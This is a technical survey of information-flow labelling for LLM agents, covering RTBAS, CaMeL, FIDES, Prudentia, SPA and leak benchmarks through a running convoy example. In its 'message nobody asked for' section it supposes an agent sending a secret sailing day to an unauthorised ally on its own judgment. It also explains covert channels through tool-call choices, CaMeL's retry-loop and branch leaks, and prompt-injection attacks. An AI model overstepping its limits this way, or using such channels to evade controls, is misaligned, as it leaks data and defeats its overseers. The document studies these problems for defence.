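TaintDroid cannot follow data through native code, the compiled libraries that Android apps call for speed. Instead, it gives the result of a library routine the marks of all the inputs. This rule covered 913 of the 2,844 routines that the researchers counted. The others handle more complicated data and need individual descriptions. The team wrote these only as needed, so some marks could be lost in routines without one.

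In May 2010, the researchers tested 30 popular apps, chosen at random from 358 that asked for internet access together with location, camera or audio data. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that carried marked data, of which 37 were clearly legitimate. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Seven sent the phone's unique identifier without mentioning this in a licence agreement, and two sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers. Overall, 20 of the 30 apps handled personal data suspiciously. Some sent the location in a binary format, so a search for coordinates would have missed it.

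The phone ran 14% slower on a processor-heavy benchmark and used 4.4% more memory. Earlier systems that tracked every machine instruction had slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 20. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) later published a longer version of *TaintDroid*. It reports a 32% slowdown and says that a similar fraction of apps potentially misused data when the study was repeated in 2012.

TaintDroid could not usefully track the subscriber number on a SIM card. The number begins with codes for the country and network, which Android uses as settings throughout the system, so the mark spread to so much unrelated data that the researchers turned this source off for their experiments. TaintDroid also does not track implicit flows, so a malicious app could evade it with a branch like line 3b. The researchers accepted this because following every branch would have required the apps' source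 code, made the phone much slower and raised more false alarms.

### Explicit secrecy

A tracker that ignores branches still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one than noninterference. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, sets out to define this weaker guarantee precisely. Costa and colleagues restate the definition for agents.

Let d be the contents of the system's memory, including any messages it has sent. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two memories agree on everything that a less cleared observer can see. Take any run that starts from d₁, complete or not, and let g be the function that repeats the changes this run made to memory, in the same order, without testing any conditions. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every memory d₂,

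d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

In the version of the program with line 3, g sends the value of `secret`. Changing the secret changes the message, so the program fails the test. With lines 3a and 3b, a run in which `secret` is 1 sets `y` to 0, then to 1, and sends it, so g sends 1 regardless of the secret. A run in which `secret` is 0 gives a different g, which always sends 0. Each function passes the test, and the definition doesn't require comparing them, which would expose the leak.

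Explicit secrecy can also be stricter than noninterference. For example, a program might send `secret` if `secret` equals 0 and otherwise send the constant 0. It always sends 0, so the observer learns nothing and noninterference holds. Explicit secrecy fails because one path copies the secret into a message.

Costa and colleagues treat a language model as a function from its context to its output, so everything the model writes counts as data, however it produced the words. If the analysis agent writes "the convoy sails on Tuesday", this is an explicit flow, even though no report contains the sentence.

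The agent's choice of action has no such protection. Suppose the logistics agent can see which of eight routine services the analysis agent has requested. If the two agents had agreed on a code, a single request could indicate which of the seven days of the week is the sailing day, without containing a word from the reports. Three choices between two services would also be enough, since they allow eight combinations.

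Costa and colleagues accept this leak. They argue that a system that satisfied noninterference would more or less have to forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret. Accepting the leak is reasonable for an agent that over-shares by accident, but not for one that is trying to reveal the date.

### One restricted document in ten

A language model poses the same problem as TaintDroid's native code on a much larger scale. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the model combines information from all the tokens in its context, and the new token is then added to that context. Any token in the context might therefore affect any later output, so the sound label for an output is still the join of the labels on everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating the flows inside a model as an open research challenge.

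Suppose the analysis agent reads ten documents. The fourth is report 2, which only US and UK readers may see, and the other nine are also open to Australian readers. After each document, the agent writes a short note about it to the Australian agent.

| Documents | Permitted readers of the context | What happens to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | US, UK, Australia | The mediator delivers all three |
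| 4 (report 2) | US, UK | The mediator blocks the note |
| 5 to 10 | US, UK | The mediator blocks all six |

Six of the seven blocked notes are about documents that Australia may read. There would have been nine such notes if report 2 had come first and none if it had come last, and the average over all ten positions is 4.5. The restriction can also spread to other agents. If the analysis agent sends the UK agent its note about document 8, the UK agent's context becomes closed to Australia too.

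This effect, known as over-tainting or label creep, makes agents complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict label policies reduced the number of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections.

But those six notes are not necessarily all harmless. Document 8 might be a list of harbour works, and the agent might have picked out the dredger's move on Monday night only because report 2 had drawn its attention to that night. Nobody can tell from the note itself. With ten documents, there are 1,024 possible combinations that could have influenced the note, and a narrower label is safe only if it covers the combination that did.

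### Regenerating the answer

Siddiqui and colleagues look for the inputs that influenced an answer, then have the model regenerate it with only those inputs in its context. According to Costa and colleagues, the new answer is about as useful as the original but can have a less restrictive label.

The system might remove report 2 from the context and ask the model to write the note on document 8 again. If the new version closely matches the old one, report 2 probably wasn't needed. The new version may go to Australia if everything left in the context is open to Australian readers.

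Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that the method takes too much computation. The number of subsets in a direct search of the input doubles with every document added. The improved version tests combinations of labels instead, which still takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical ordering with four to six levels. They also object that the method labels only the model's response and doesn't cover tool calls or check the label against a policy.

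The second round of writing makes the method safe even when the estimate of influence is wrong. Suppose the system wrongly decides that report 2 had no influence. It sends the new note, which the model wrote without report 2, so the worst likely result is a less useful note that leaves out the dredger. If the system instead removed the restriction from the original note, a sentence that depended on report 2 could leave under too low a label.

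A small implicit flow remains because the system chose the inputs by comparing the new answer with one that did depend on report 2. A recipient who could work out which documents the system kept might learn something from that choice.

### RTBAS

RTBAS, short for Robust Tool-Based Agent System, makes the selection before the model writes and needs far fewer calls. It divides the agent's context into labelled regions, such as a document or a field in an email, and handles each action as follows:

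1. A screener selects the regions that the next message or tool call is likely to depend on.
2. The system takes the join of their labels. Call this label L.
3. A redactor removes every region with a label that may not flow to L.
4. The model writes the message or tool call from what remains.
5. The mediator compares L with the policy for that tool. If the call isn't allowed, the user may approve it or refuse.
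6. The result of the call goes into the context with the join of L and the tool's own label.

When the analysis agent writes to the Australian agent about berth times, the screener might select report 1 and the port schedule. L is then SECRET with all three countries as readers. The redactor removes report 2 and any earlier note in which the agent worked out the sailing day, since that note has the more restrictive label. If the screener includes report 2, L excludes Australia and the mediator holds the message. If the screener leaves out report 2 by mistake, the model has to write without it, so a missed influence makes the message less useful, as it does with regeneration.

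Zhong and colleagues tested two kinds of screener. One is a second language model that reads the whole context and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention scores to estimate how much harder an output token would be to predict if a given input token were hidden. This second screener needs a first draft written from the full context. A small open model then computes the scores, because the internal values of commercial models aren't available, and a small neural network uses the scores to classify each region as relevant or not. That network was right 81% of the time on test data.

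The scores alone would be a poor basis for a label. In a study of 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls, 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated data were below 0.2, but so were 14% of the scores for data that GPT-4o's calls depended on and 44% of those for data that Claude's calls depended on. A system that dropped the labels of all data scoring below 0.2 without hiding the text would miss nearly half of the dependencies in the Claude runs.

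In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o and 629 attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies. With RTBAS, agents completed up to 3% fewer tasks under attack than with no defence, and 7% to 10% fewer when there was no attack. In one case the injected text was in material labelled as trusted, and the system didn't track it.

A second test is closer to the convoy problem. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping, in which the context already held private data such as card numbers and past orders. A good system would ask the user before a call that disclosed private data and make other calls without asking.

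| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS with a model as screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The paper's definitions swap the two kinds of error, but its discussion of the results fits only the reading used here. The four failures to ask aren't necessarily leaks, because the redactor hides private regions that the screener overlooks. The agent might then try to book a flight without the card number, for example.

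The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call would disclose. The language model got the full set right 70% of the time and the attention scores 57%, compared with 56.7% for assuming that every call disclosed everything. On the banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the time and cost of a run. The language-model screener raised the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

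The guarantee holds only if data is labeled correctly and tools preserve the labels. RTBAS treats a region without a label as public and trusted, so if a clerk forgets to label report 2, anyone may receive it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent with both tools could send itself the sailing date, read it back as public data and forward it to anyone.

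The screener has also read everything, including report 2, and its choice of L can depend on what it read. With six possible labels, that choice could reveal up to 2.6 bits per message (log₂ 6). Such an accidental leak seems unlikely, but redaction doesn't rule it out.

### Measuring how much an input matters

Some newer work tries to measure influence inside the model. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the internal representation of one part of the input and calculates how much the probabilities of the model's possible outputs change. A part that barely changes them carries little information into the answer. A system can then label individual passages by their effect on a particular action.

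According to *Sightline* (2026), GIF uses gradients and Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a set of probabilities is to a small change. If δ is a small change to the representation of report 2 and F is the Fisher information matrix, the distance between the old and new output probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀFδ.

If this is zero for every direction of δ, small changes to report 2 have no effect on the output at this level of approximation. GIF describes its method as locally sound, which means the claim covers only small changes. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" in a report isn't a small change, and a model could ignore tiny disturbances to the word while still responding to a different day. The calculation also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

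GIF compares the amount of information flow with a limit above which the system should intervene or require declassification. It is hard to see where to set that limit for short conclusions. Whether a convoy sails this week is one bit of information, and the day it sails is less than three bits. A harmless change of tone might carry more information than that, so a limit high enough to allow ordinary messages could also allow one that reveals the day.

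*Sightline* raises a related problem with any method that discards inputs. In ordinary code, an analysis can safely drop an input if no chain of instructions connects it to the result. This kind of proof isn't available for a language model, and a real flow may produce only a faint signal. *Sightline* therefore argues that an analysis can rely on a narrower label only if the method's rate of missed flows is also reported.

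Such a rate helps with planning. If a method misses 1% of real influences and an agent sends 200 messages a day that depend on restricted documents, about two will leave each day under too low a label. A system could replace the single label with probabilities, such as a 3% chance that a message depends on report 2, but someone would still have to decide whether 3% is low enough to send the message to Australia. The miss rate would be a poor guide to a hijacked agent's messages, as it is for a language model that reviews messages in a guard.

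It would be safer to use these measurements to screen documents. A system could use GIF's estimate to decide which documents to keep, remove the others and have the model write the message again. An error in the estimate would then make the message worse but would not give it too low a label. This would require at least one more model call.

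## Agents built to enforce labels on their own tool calls

Any method that narrows a label has to estimate which documents influenced a message. Several agent designs since 2023 avoid having to estimate this by keeping restricted or untrusted documents away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Ordinary code stores each document in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels on the stored data against a policy.

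### One model to plan and another to read

The software developer Simon Willison proposed an early version of this idea, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the pattern as having a privileged model that makes the plan and requests tool calls, but never reads untrusted data directly. A second, quarantined model reads that data, but has no tools and can only return a value.

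Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The privileged model could request these steps:

1. Read the emails. The code stores them as `#emails`.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise `#emails`. The code stores the answer as `#summary`.
3. Send `#summary` to the colleague.

Costa and colleagues point out that hidden instructions in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The instructions can't change the recipient, because the privileged model never reads them.

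The pattern works less well when the next step depends on what a document contains. An assistant can't complete "the tasks due today" on a to-do list without reading them. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They put over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks in this group, but only 5% of its workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. The convoy task is also data-dependent if the analysis agent has to use the sailing day to decide whether to order tugs.

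### CaMeL's interpreter and its leaks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write a program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program, and the model never sees the values it produces. For the convoy, the program might be:

```
r1  = read("report 1")
r2  = read("report 2")
p   = read("port schedule")
day = ask_quarantined("Which day does the convoy sail?", r1, r2, p)
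send("UK agent", day)
```

According to *SPA*, CaMeL tags each value with "capabilities", which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy for checking these capabilities. The policy for `send` could require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. Here `day` carries the restrictions of all three documents, so the interpreter would send `day` to the UK agent but refuse to send it to the Australian one. Separate policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but a mistake in any policy could allow a call that should be blocked.

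Garby and colleagues found gaps in the interpreter itself. If a program tries to send a message inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL blocks the message. But the program can set a variable inside the branch and use that variable later to decide whether to send. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the assignment runs, so it has the same flaw as the simple taint tracker that left `y` unmarked.

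A second leak comes from the ordinary Python loop around the interpreter, which restarts the task after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and a program could extract the whole secret through repeated attempts. Three bits would be enough to reveal the sailing day. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text string made it trusted.

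They then reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, running 16 tasks three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5 when policy checks were off, but 18 with each model when they were on. The margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because there are so few different tasks, but the drop is large for both models.

The checks provided only part of CaMeL's protection. Garby and colleagues paired the 16 tasks with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a reasonable plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker can't steal money through a program that only summarises recent transactions. Writing the program before reading any untrusted data usually defeats these attacks without labels.

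One odd exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. With the checks off, the model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. This let the attacker control the tools even though the model had never read the attack.

### The FIDES planning loop

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The model can also look inside a variable, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards. The loop works as follows:

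1. **Request.** The user's message enters the model's context. By default, FIDES labels it trusted and public.
2. **Choice.** The model requests a tool call or gives its final answer. Its output takes the label of everything in its context.
3. **Expansion.** If the call's arguments contain variable names, FIDES replaces the names with the stored values. Each value keeps its own label.
4. **Policy check.** FIDES compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run. In the experiments, the model received an error message and could try something else.
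5. **Execution.** The tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read.
6. **Hiding.** FIDES examines each part of the result. If a part's label would make the context more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a new variable and shows the model only the name. The model sees the other parts in full.

The loop then returns to the choice step. Hiding is selective, so the model can receive an email's trusted timestamp, for instance, while the untrusted body stays in a variable.

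The model can use hidden text in two ways. It can inspect the variable, which puts the text in its own context and raises the context's label. Or it can send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable, labeled with the join of the labels on the context and any variables used. FIDES can also limit the answer to a small type, such as yes or no, which a policy may treat more leniently.

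Suppose an officer asks the analysis agent to send the sailing day to the UK agent and the berth times to the Australian agent. All the documents come from trusted sources, so only the reader sets matter here.

| Step | What the planning model sees | Permitted readers of the new data | Permitted readers of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | The full request | anyone | anyone |
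| Read report 1 | `#r1` | US, UK, Australia | anyone |
| Read report 2 | `#r2` | US, UK | anyone |
| Read the port schedule | The full schedule | anyone | anyone |
| Have the quarantined model work out the day | `#day` | US, UK | anyone |
| Send `#day` to the UK agent | `#receipt` | US, UK | anyone |
| Send the berth times to the Australian agent | The receipt | anyone | anyone |

Both messages get through. Even the UK agent's receipt goes into a variable, because a tool's result takes the labels of its arguments.

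This largely solves the over-tainting problem. In the earlier example with ten documents, opening report 2 blocked the agent's notes on six other documents that Australia was allowed to read. With FIDES, the agent can give the quarantined model one document at a time, and only the note on report 2 stays blocked. But if the planning model inspects `#day`, its context can no longer be shared with Australia, and the recipient check blocks anything it then writes to the Australian agent, including the berth times.

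Hiding the conclusion also makes the agent less likely to forward it without being asked. The quarantined model works out that the convoy sails on Tuesday but has no tools for sending messages, while the planning model can send messages but doesn't have the day in its context. The planning model could still try to send `#day` to the Australian agent. An analysis agent that has to act on its conclusions will also often need to inspect them.

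FIDES labels requests as public by default, which could cause trouble. If the officer writes "the convoy sails on Tuesday, so book three tugs", FIDES treats the sailing day as public unless someone has configured a stricter label for the request. FIDES also doesn't check the final answer to the user, so it relies on the user being allowed to see everything the agent has read.

### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

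Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using attacks that named the tools available to the agent. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. These figures exclude cases that the researchers considered harmless or that AgentDojo had misjudged. With policy checks, none succeeded against either agent.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

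| Tasks | Basic agent without checks, GPT-4o | Basic agent with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | Basic agent with checks, o1 | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up variable names or read untrusted data that it didn't need. o1 used variables better, so current models would probably improve on these results. Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy is supposed to stop an untrusted file from causing a payment.

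One task succeeded for the wrong reason. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could read the amounts, which were trusted, but not the transaction descriptions, which were stored in variables. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. FIDES allowed this because only trusted data had influenced the decision, and it does not check whether a decision is sound.

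For the convoy, the main limitation of these experiments is that FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, so a SECRET report from a trusted source would have gone straight into the planning model's context. The convoy example follows the algorithm as Costa and colleagues define it, which also hides secret data. Their results don't show how many tasks a model could complete with that much data hidden.

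### Counting human approvals

Agents with policy checks look worse than unprotected agents when judged by how many tasks they complete. In their February 2026 paper, Kolluri and colleagues argue that this usual comparison is unfair because people rarely let an unprotected agent act alone. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, can read without permission but asks the user to approve other tool calls. Earlier evaluations in effect gave unprotected agents every approval they needed and protected agents none.

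They therefore propose two measures of autonomy. HITL ("human in the loop") load is the total number of human approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the percentage of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 is the percentage completed with no approvals. An agent with labels needs approval only when a call fails the policy check, while an agent without labels has to ask before every consequential call.

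Fewer requests could also reduce what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, the same careless approval that false alarms may cause among a guard's reviewers. Their measures don't test this, because they assume the human approves every request in a successful run.

Prudentia, their own agent, extends FIDES with planning that takes the policy into account. The planning model receives each tool's policy and the current label of its own context, so it can predict which calls will fail. Before inspecting a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

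Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. Suppose an untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one. When no consequential calls will follow, the agent can skip the request and let its context become untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for declassification because whether to release private information depends so much on the situation. The user has to approve each call instead.

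These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini:

| Agent | HITL load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia had a HITL load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The load counts only completed tasks, so failing more tasks lowers it, but a 2.5 percentage point drop in completion is too small to explain why the load nearly halved.

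On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit through a browser, no attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. Against the basic agent, 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded, depending on the site and the model. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires reading what strangers have written. An analysis agent would usually have to read such text.

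### Labels that outlast a request

An agent that works over several days needs labels on its memory too. *SPA*, from August 2026, gives the example of an assistant that reads an invoice on Monday and saves the details, including an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. If the saved details no longer have a label, nothing marks the account number as untrusted.

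SPA's planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, so SPA can work out in advance where data will go. A checker applies labels to every step, including steps inside branches. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't ask the model for another, because an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

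After a successful run, SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. In later runs, the planning model receives only the description. Suppose the analysis agent has saved "Tuesday" with the description "day on which the convoy sails", and the officer later asks it to brief the Australian agent. The model may add a step to retrieve the saved result because its description seems relevant. The checker then restores the original label and rejects the plan because Australia isn't a permitted reader. This blocks the harmless parts of the briefing too, so the officer would have to make a narrower request.

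SPA as described sets a secrecy limit for each tool, not for each recipient. An administrator would therefore need to create one tool for messaging the UK agent and another for the Australian agent. A single tool for all messages would need a limit low enough for its least cleared recipient.

To test SPA's memory, its developers split AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of two to five requests. When an earlier request had saved a useful result, later plans retrieved it in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% with label checks off. With gpt-5.4-nano, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, compared with 0.3% without the checks. Few attacks succeeded even without the checks because the agent already planned before reading any tool results. The developers acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack, designed for single requests, was a weak test of instructions stored in memory that take effect later.

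### A proof for agent programs

FIDES's confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of tool calls. Garby and colleagues prove probabilistic noninterference, a stronger property, for every program written in their LLMbda calculus. These programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code the model has written. Labels apply to conversations as well as values.

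Suppose two runs of an agent program differ only in whether the SECRET data gives Monday or Tuesday as the sailing day, and the logistics agent sees outcome q with probability μ(q) in the first case and ν(q) in the second. If the program always finishes, the theorem guarantees that μ = ν. The language model's output can still be random, but the probabilities of what the logistics agent sees can't depend on the secret.

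If the program sometimes fails to finish, the theorem allows a limited difference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities of not finishing in the two cases. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. If the program fails to finish 10% of the time when the day is Monday and 2% of the time when it is Tuesday, the left side can be at most 6%.

The calculus avoids CaMeL's problem with branches by stopping the program if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation. Whether the program finishes can still reveal one bit of the secret. Garby and colleagues accept this leak, but their agent's retry loop runs inside the calculus, so the program can't repeat the leak freely, as it can with CaMeL.

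The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Tools and data sources are part of the program. The model of the system doesn't include real services outside it.
- The developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks in every tool that can cause harm.
- The language model's answers follow fixed probabilities for a given conversation. Garby and colleagues use this assumption to connect their proof to the software that calls the model.

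The proof holds even if an attacker has completely taken over the language model, because the code the model writes still has to pass the checks in the tools. The program may endorse untrusted data, which weakens the protection against prompt injection, but a second theorem shows that endorsement doesn't weaken the protection for secrets. For example, the analysis agent could endorse a port schedule from a public website without making it easier to send the sailing day to the port.

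Garby and colleagues verified the theorems and wrote the interpreter in Lean, a proof-checking system. They also built an agent called Randori, which tries out its plan on simulated tools before using the real ones. With policy checks always on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data in its plans. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had changed the file.

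### The message nobody asked for

These experiments all measure attacks from outside the agent. Like Costa and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and *SPA* excludes alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. A zero success rate for prompt injection is therefore no evidence that these agents would stop a model that sent Australia information about the convoy without any outside attack.

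The outcome depends on the policy for tools that send data. Kolluri and colleagues use two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call if only trusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send the data if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Prudentia requires a trusted action for consequential tools such as payments. For most tools that send data out, it accepts either a trusted action or a permitted flow. This lets a user send a document to a new colleague who isn't on the document's reader list. Costa and colleagues reason that a release to a recipient who isn't permitted can be assumed intentional if the context is trusted.

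That reasoning depends on the planning model doing what the user wants. Suppose nobody has asked the analysis agent to contact the Australian agent, but it decides to send the sailing day because an Australian escort ship would be safer if its crew knew it. The message's permitted readers are M = {US, UK} and its recipients are R = {Australia}, so it fails the permitted-flow test, R ⊆ M. But it passes the trusted-action test because all the documents are trusted, so the agent may send it under the "either" rule.

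| Context | Recipient | Either test is enough | Recipient must be permitted | Both tests are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | UK agent | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Trusted | Australian agent | **Sends** | Blocks | Blocks |
| Untrusted | UK agent | Sends | Sends | Blocks |
| Untrusted | Australian agent | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The "either" rule would stop the unauthorised message if the agent had read an untrusted web page first. On a SECRET network where most documents come from trusted sources, the rule would rarely block anything. Hiding untrusted data from the planning model makes this worse, because it keeps the model's context trusted. The model could send `#day` to the Australian agent without reading its contents, and the call would still pass the trusted-action test.

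Requiring a permitted recipient closes this gap for all three kinds of sender. In FIDES, an agent could still signal the day through its choice of tool calls, but it could not do so in a program that meets the assumptions of the LLMbda theorem.

The available results don't isolate how many tasks this stricter rule would block. In the experiments by Costa and colleagues, only the tool for adding people to a calendar event required both tests, while SPA requires both for every tool. SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on. On the sequences of requests, it completed 62.5% and 35.3%, respectively. But most of the rejected plans failed because they used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data, so the recipient test alone would probably block far fewer tasks. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, for instance, Costa and colleagues found no cases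 where a message would have reached someone who wasn't allowed to read it.

The recipient rule could disrupt more work in an office where people regularly ask agents to share documents with new readers, because it would block every such request until someone approved it. Prudentia already sends calls that fail its policy to the user, so it could handle these the same way, and the HITL load would measure the extra work. For the convoy, though, the user's approval may not be enough. If the officer running the analysis agent has no authority to release the information in report 2, the request has to go to someone in the US government who does.

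## Checking messages between agents by recipient

Most defences for multi-agent systems leave messages between agents unchecked. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that four popular multi-agent frameworks had no way to intercept these messages. A company using these frameworks would usually check only the final answer.

### Leaks behind a clean answer

AgentLeak measures how much such a company would miss. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives the agents a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. A channel has leaked if any other field appears in it. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and kept 4,979 pairs of runs. To find leaks, they searched for planted marker strings and for patterns such as card numbers, then had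 a language model look for paraphrases.

| Where a private field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | no such channel | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | no such channel | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leakage in the final answers but increased it across the whole system. In 2,076 of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. The paper's abstract describes this as 41.7% of violations, but it is 41.7% of all runs, including those that leaked nothing. An audit of final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that did leak.

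Attacks made little difference to how often messages between agents leaked data, which happened in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest one. A smaller test without attacks found rates of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but the rate there was just as high without an attacker, so the choice of scenarios and setup probably matters a lot. The choice of model also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data through messages between agents in 28.1% of its runs, and Mistral Large in 96.2%. All five models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

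In a separate test of defences, an output filter reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1%, but internal channels still leaked in 31% of runs. The researchers built a prototype that also redacted internal messages and memory. On 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the tasks that were no longer completed were ones where agents had a legitimate need to share data.

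AgentLeak counts a field as leaked if the task didn't require sending it, regardless of who received it. This measures over-sharing well, but it can't distinguish a UK agent that is allowed to know the sailing date from an Australian agent that isn't.

### Adding agents adds recipients

Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of these scenarios and changed only the arrangement of the agents, keeping the tasks, private values and permissions the same. Their main experiment used Qwen3-32B, an open model, in the LangGraph framework. The ranges below cover runs with and without attacks.

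| Arrangement | Agents | Scenarios where a private value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 34.4–38.6% |
| Peer to peer | 4, 7 or 10 | 43.1–47.8% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9–52.2% |

The share of scenarios with a leak anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The two-agent arrangement has a rate of 0% by definition because it has no added agents. The added agents in the other arrangements had no permission to see the private values, so those rows measure how often agents told an added agent something without regard to whether it was entitled to know.

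In 84% to 86% of the paper's scenarios, a private value reached some unauthorised recipient, old or new. This figure is harder to interpret because, by the paper's definitions, all of these scenarios should also count as leaks, yet only about 61% do.

The same arrangements gave very different rates with other models, from 9.3% to 11.5% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and from 57.1% to 65.8% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's low average combines very different rates for different types of information. In the hierarchy, it almost never forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6% of cases and internal notes in 36.4%. This difference matters for conclusions because an analyst's inference resembles an internal note much more than an account number.

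Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, studied networks with an attacker inside. Their test, called MAMA, gives one agent a private document. Another agent tries to extract the contents over as many as ten rounds by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. Each agent can read only its neighbours' messages. With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the private items when every agent was linked to every other, and 13.0% when they formed a chain. Distance made a large difference within the chain:

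| Links between attacker and target | Private items recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

These rows start from an agent at the end of the chain. GPT-4o leaked far less, 4.5% when fully connected and 2.2% in a chain. Most leaks happened in the first three rounds. Times and places leaked most readily and regulated identifiers hardly at all, so details such as a convoy's sailing time would be especially hard to protect.

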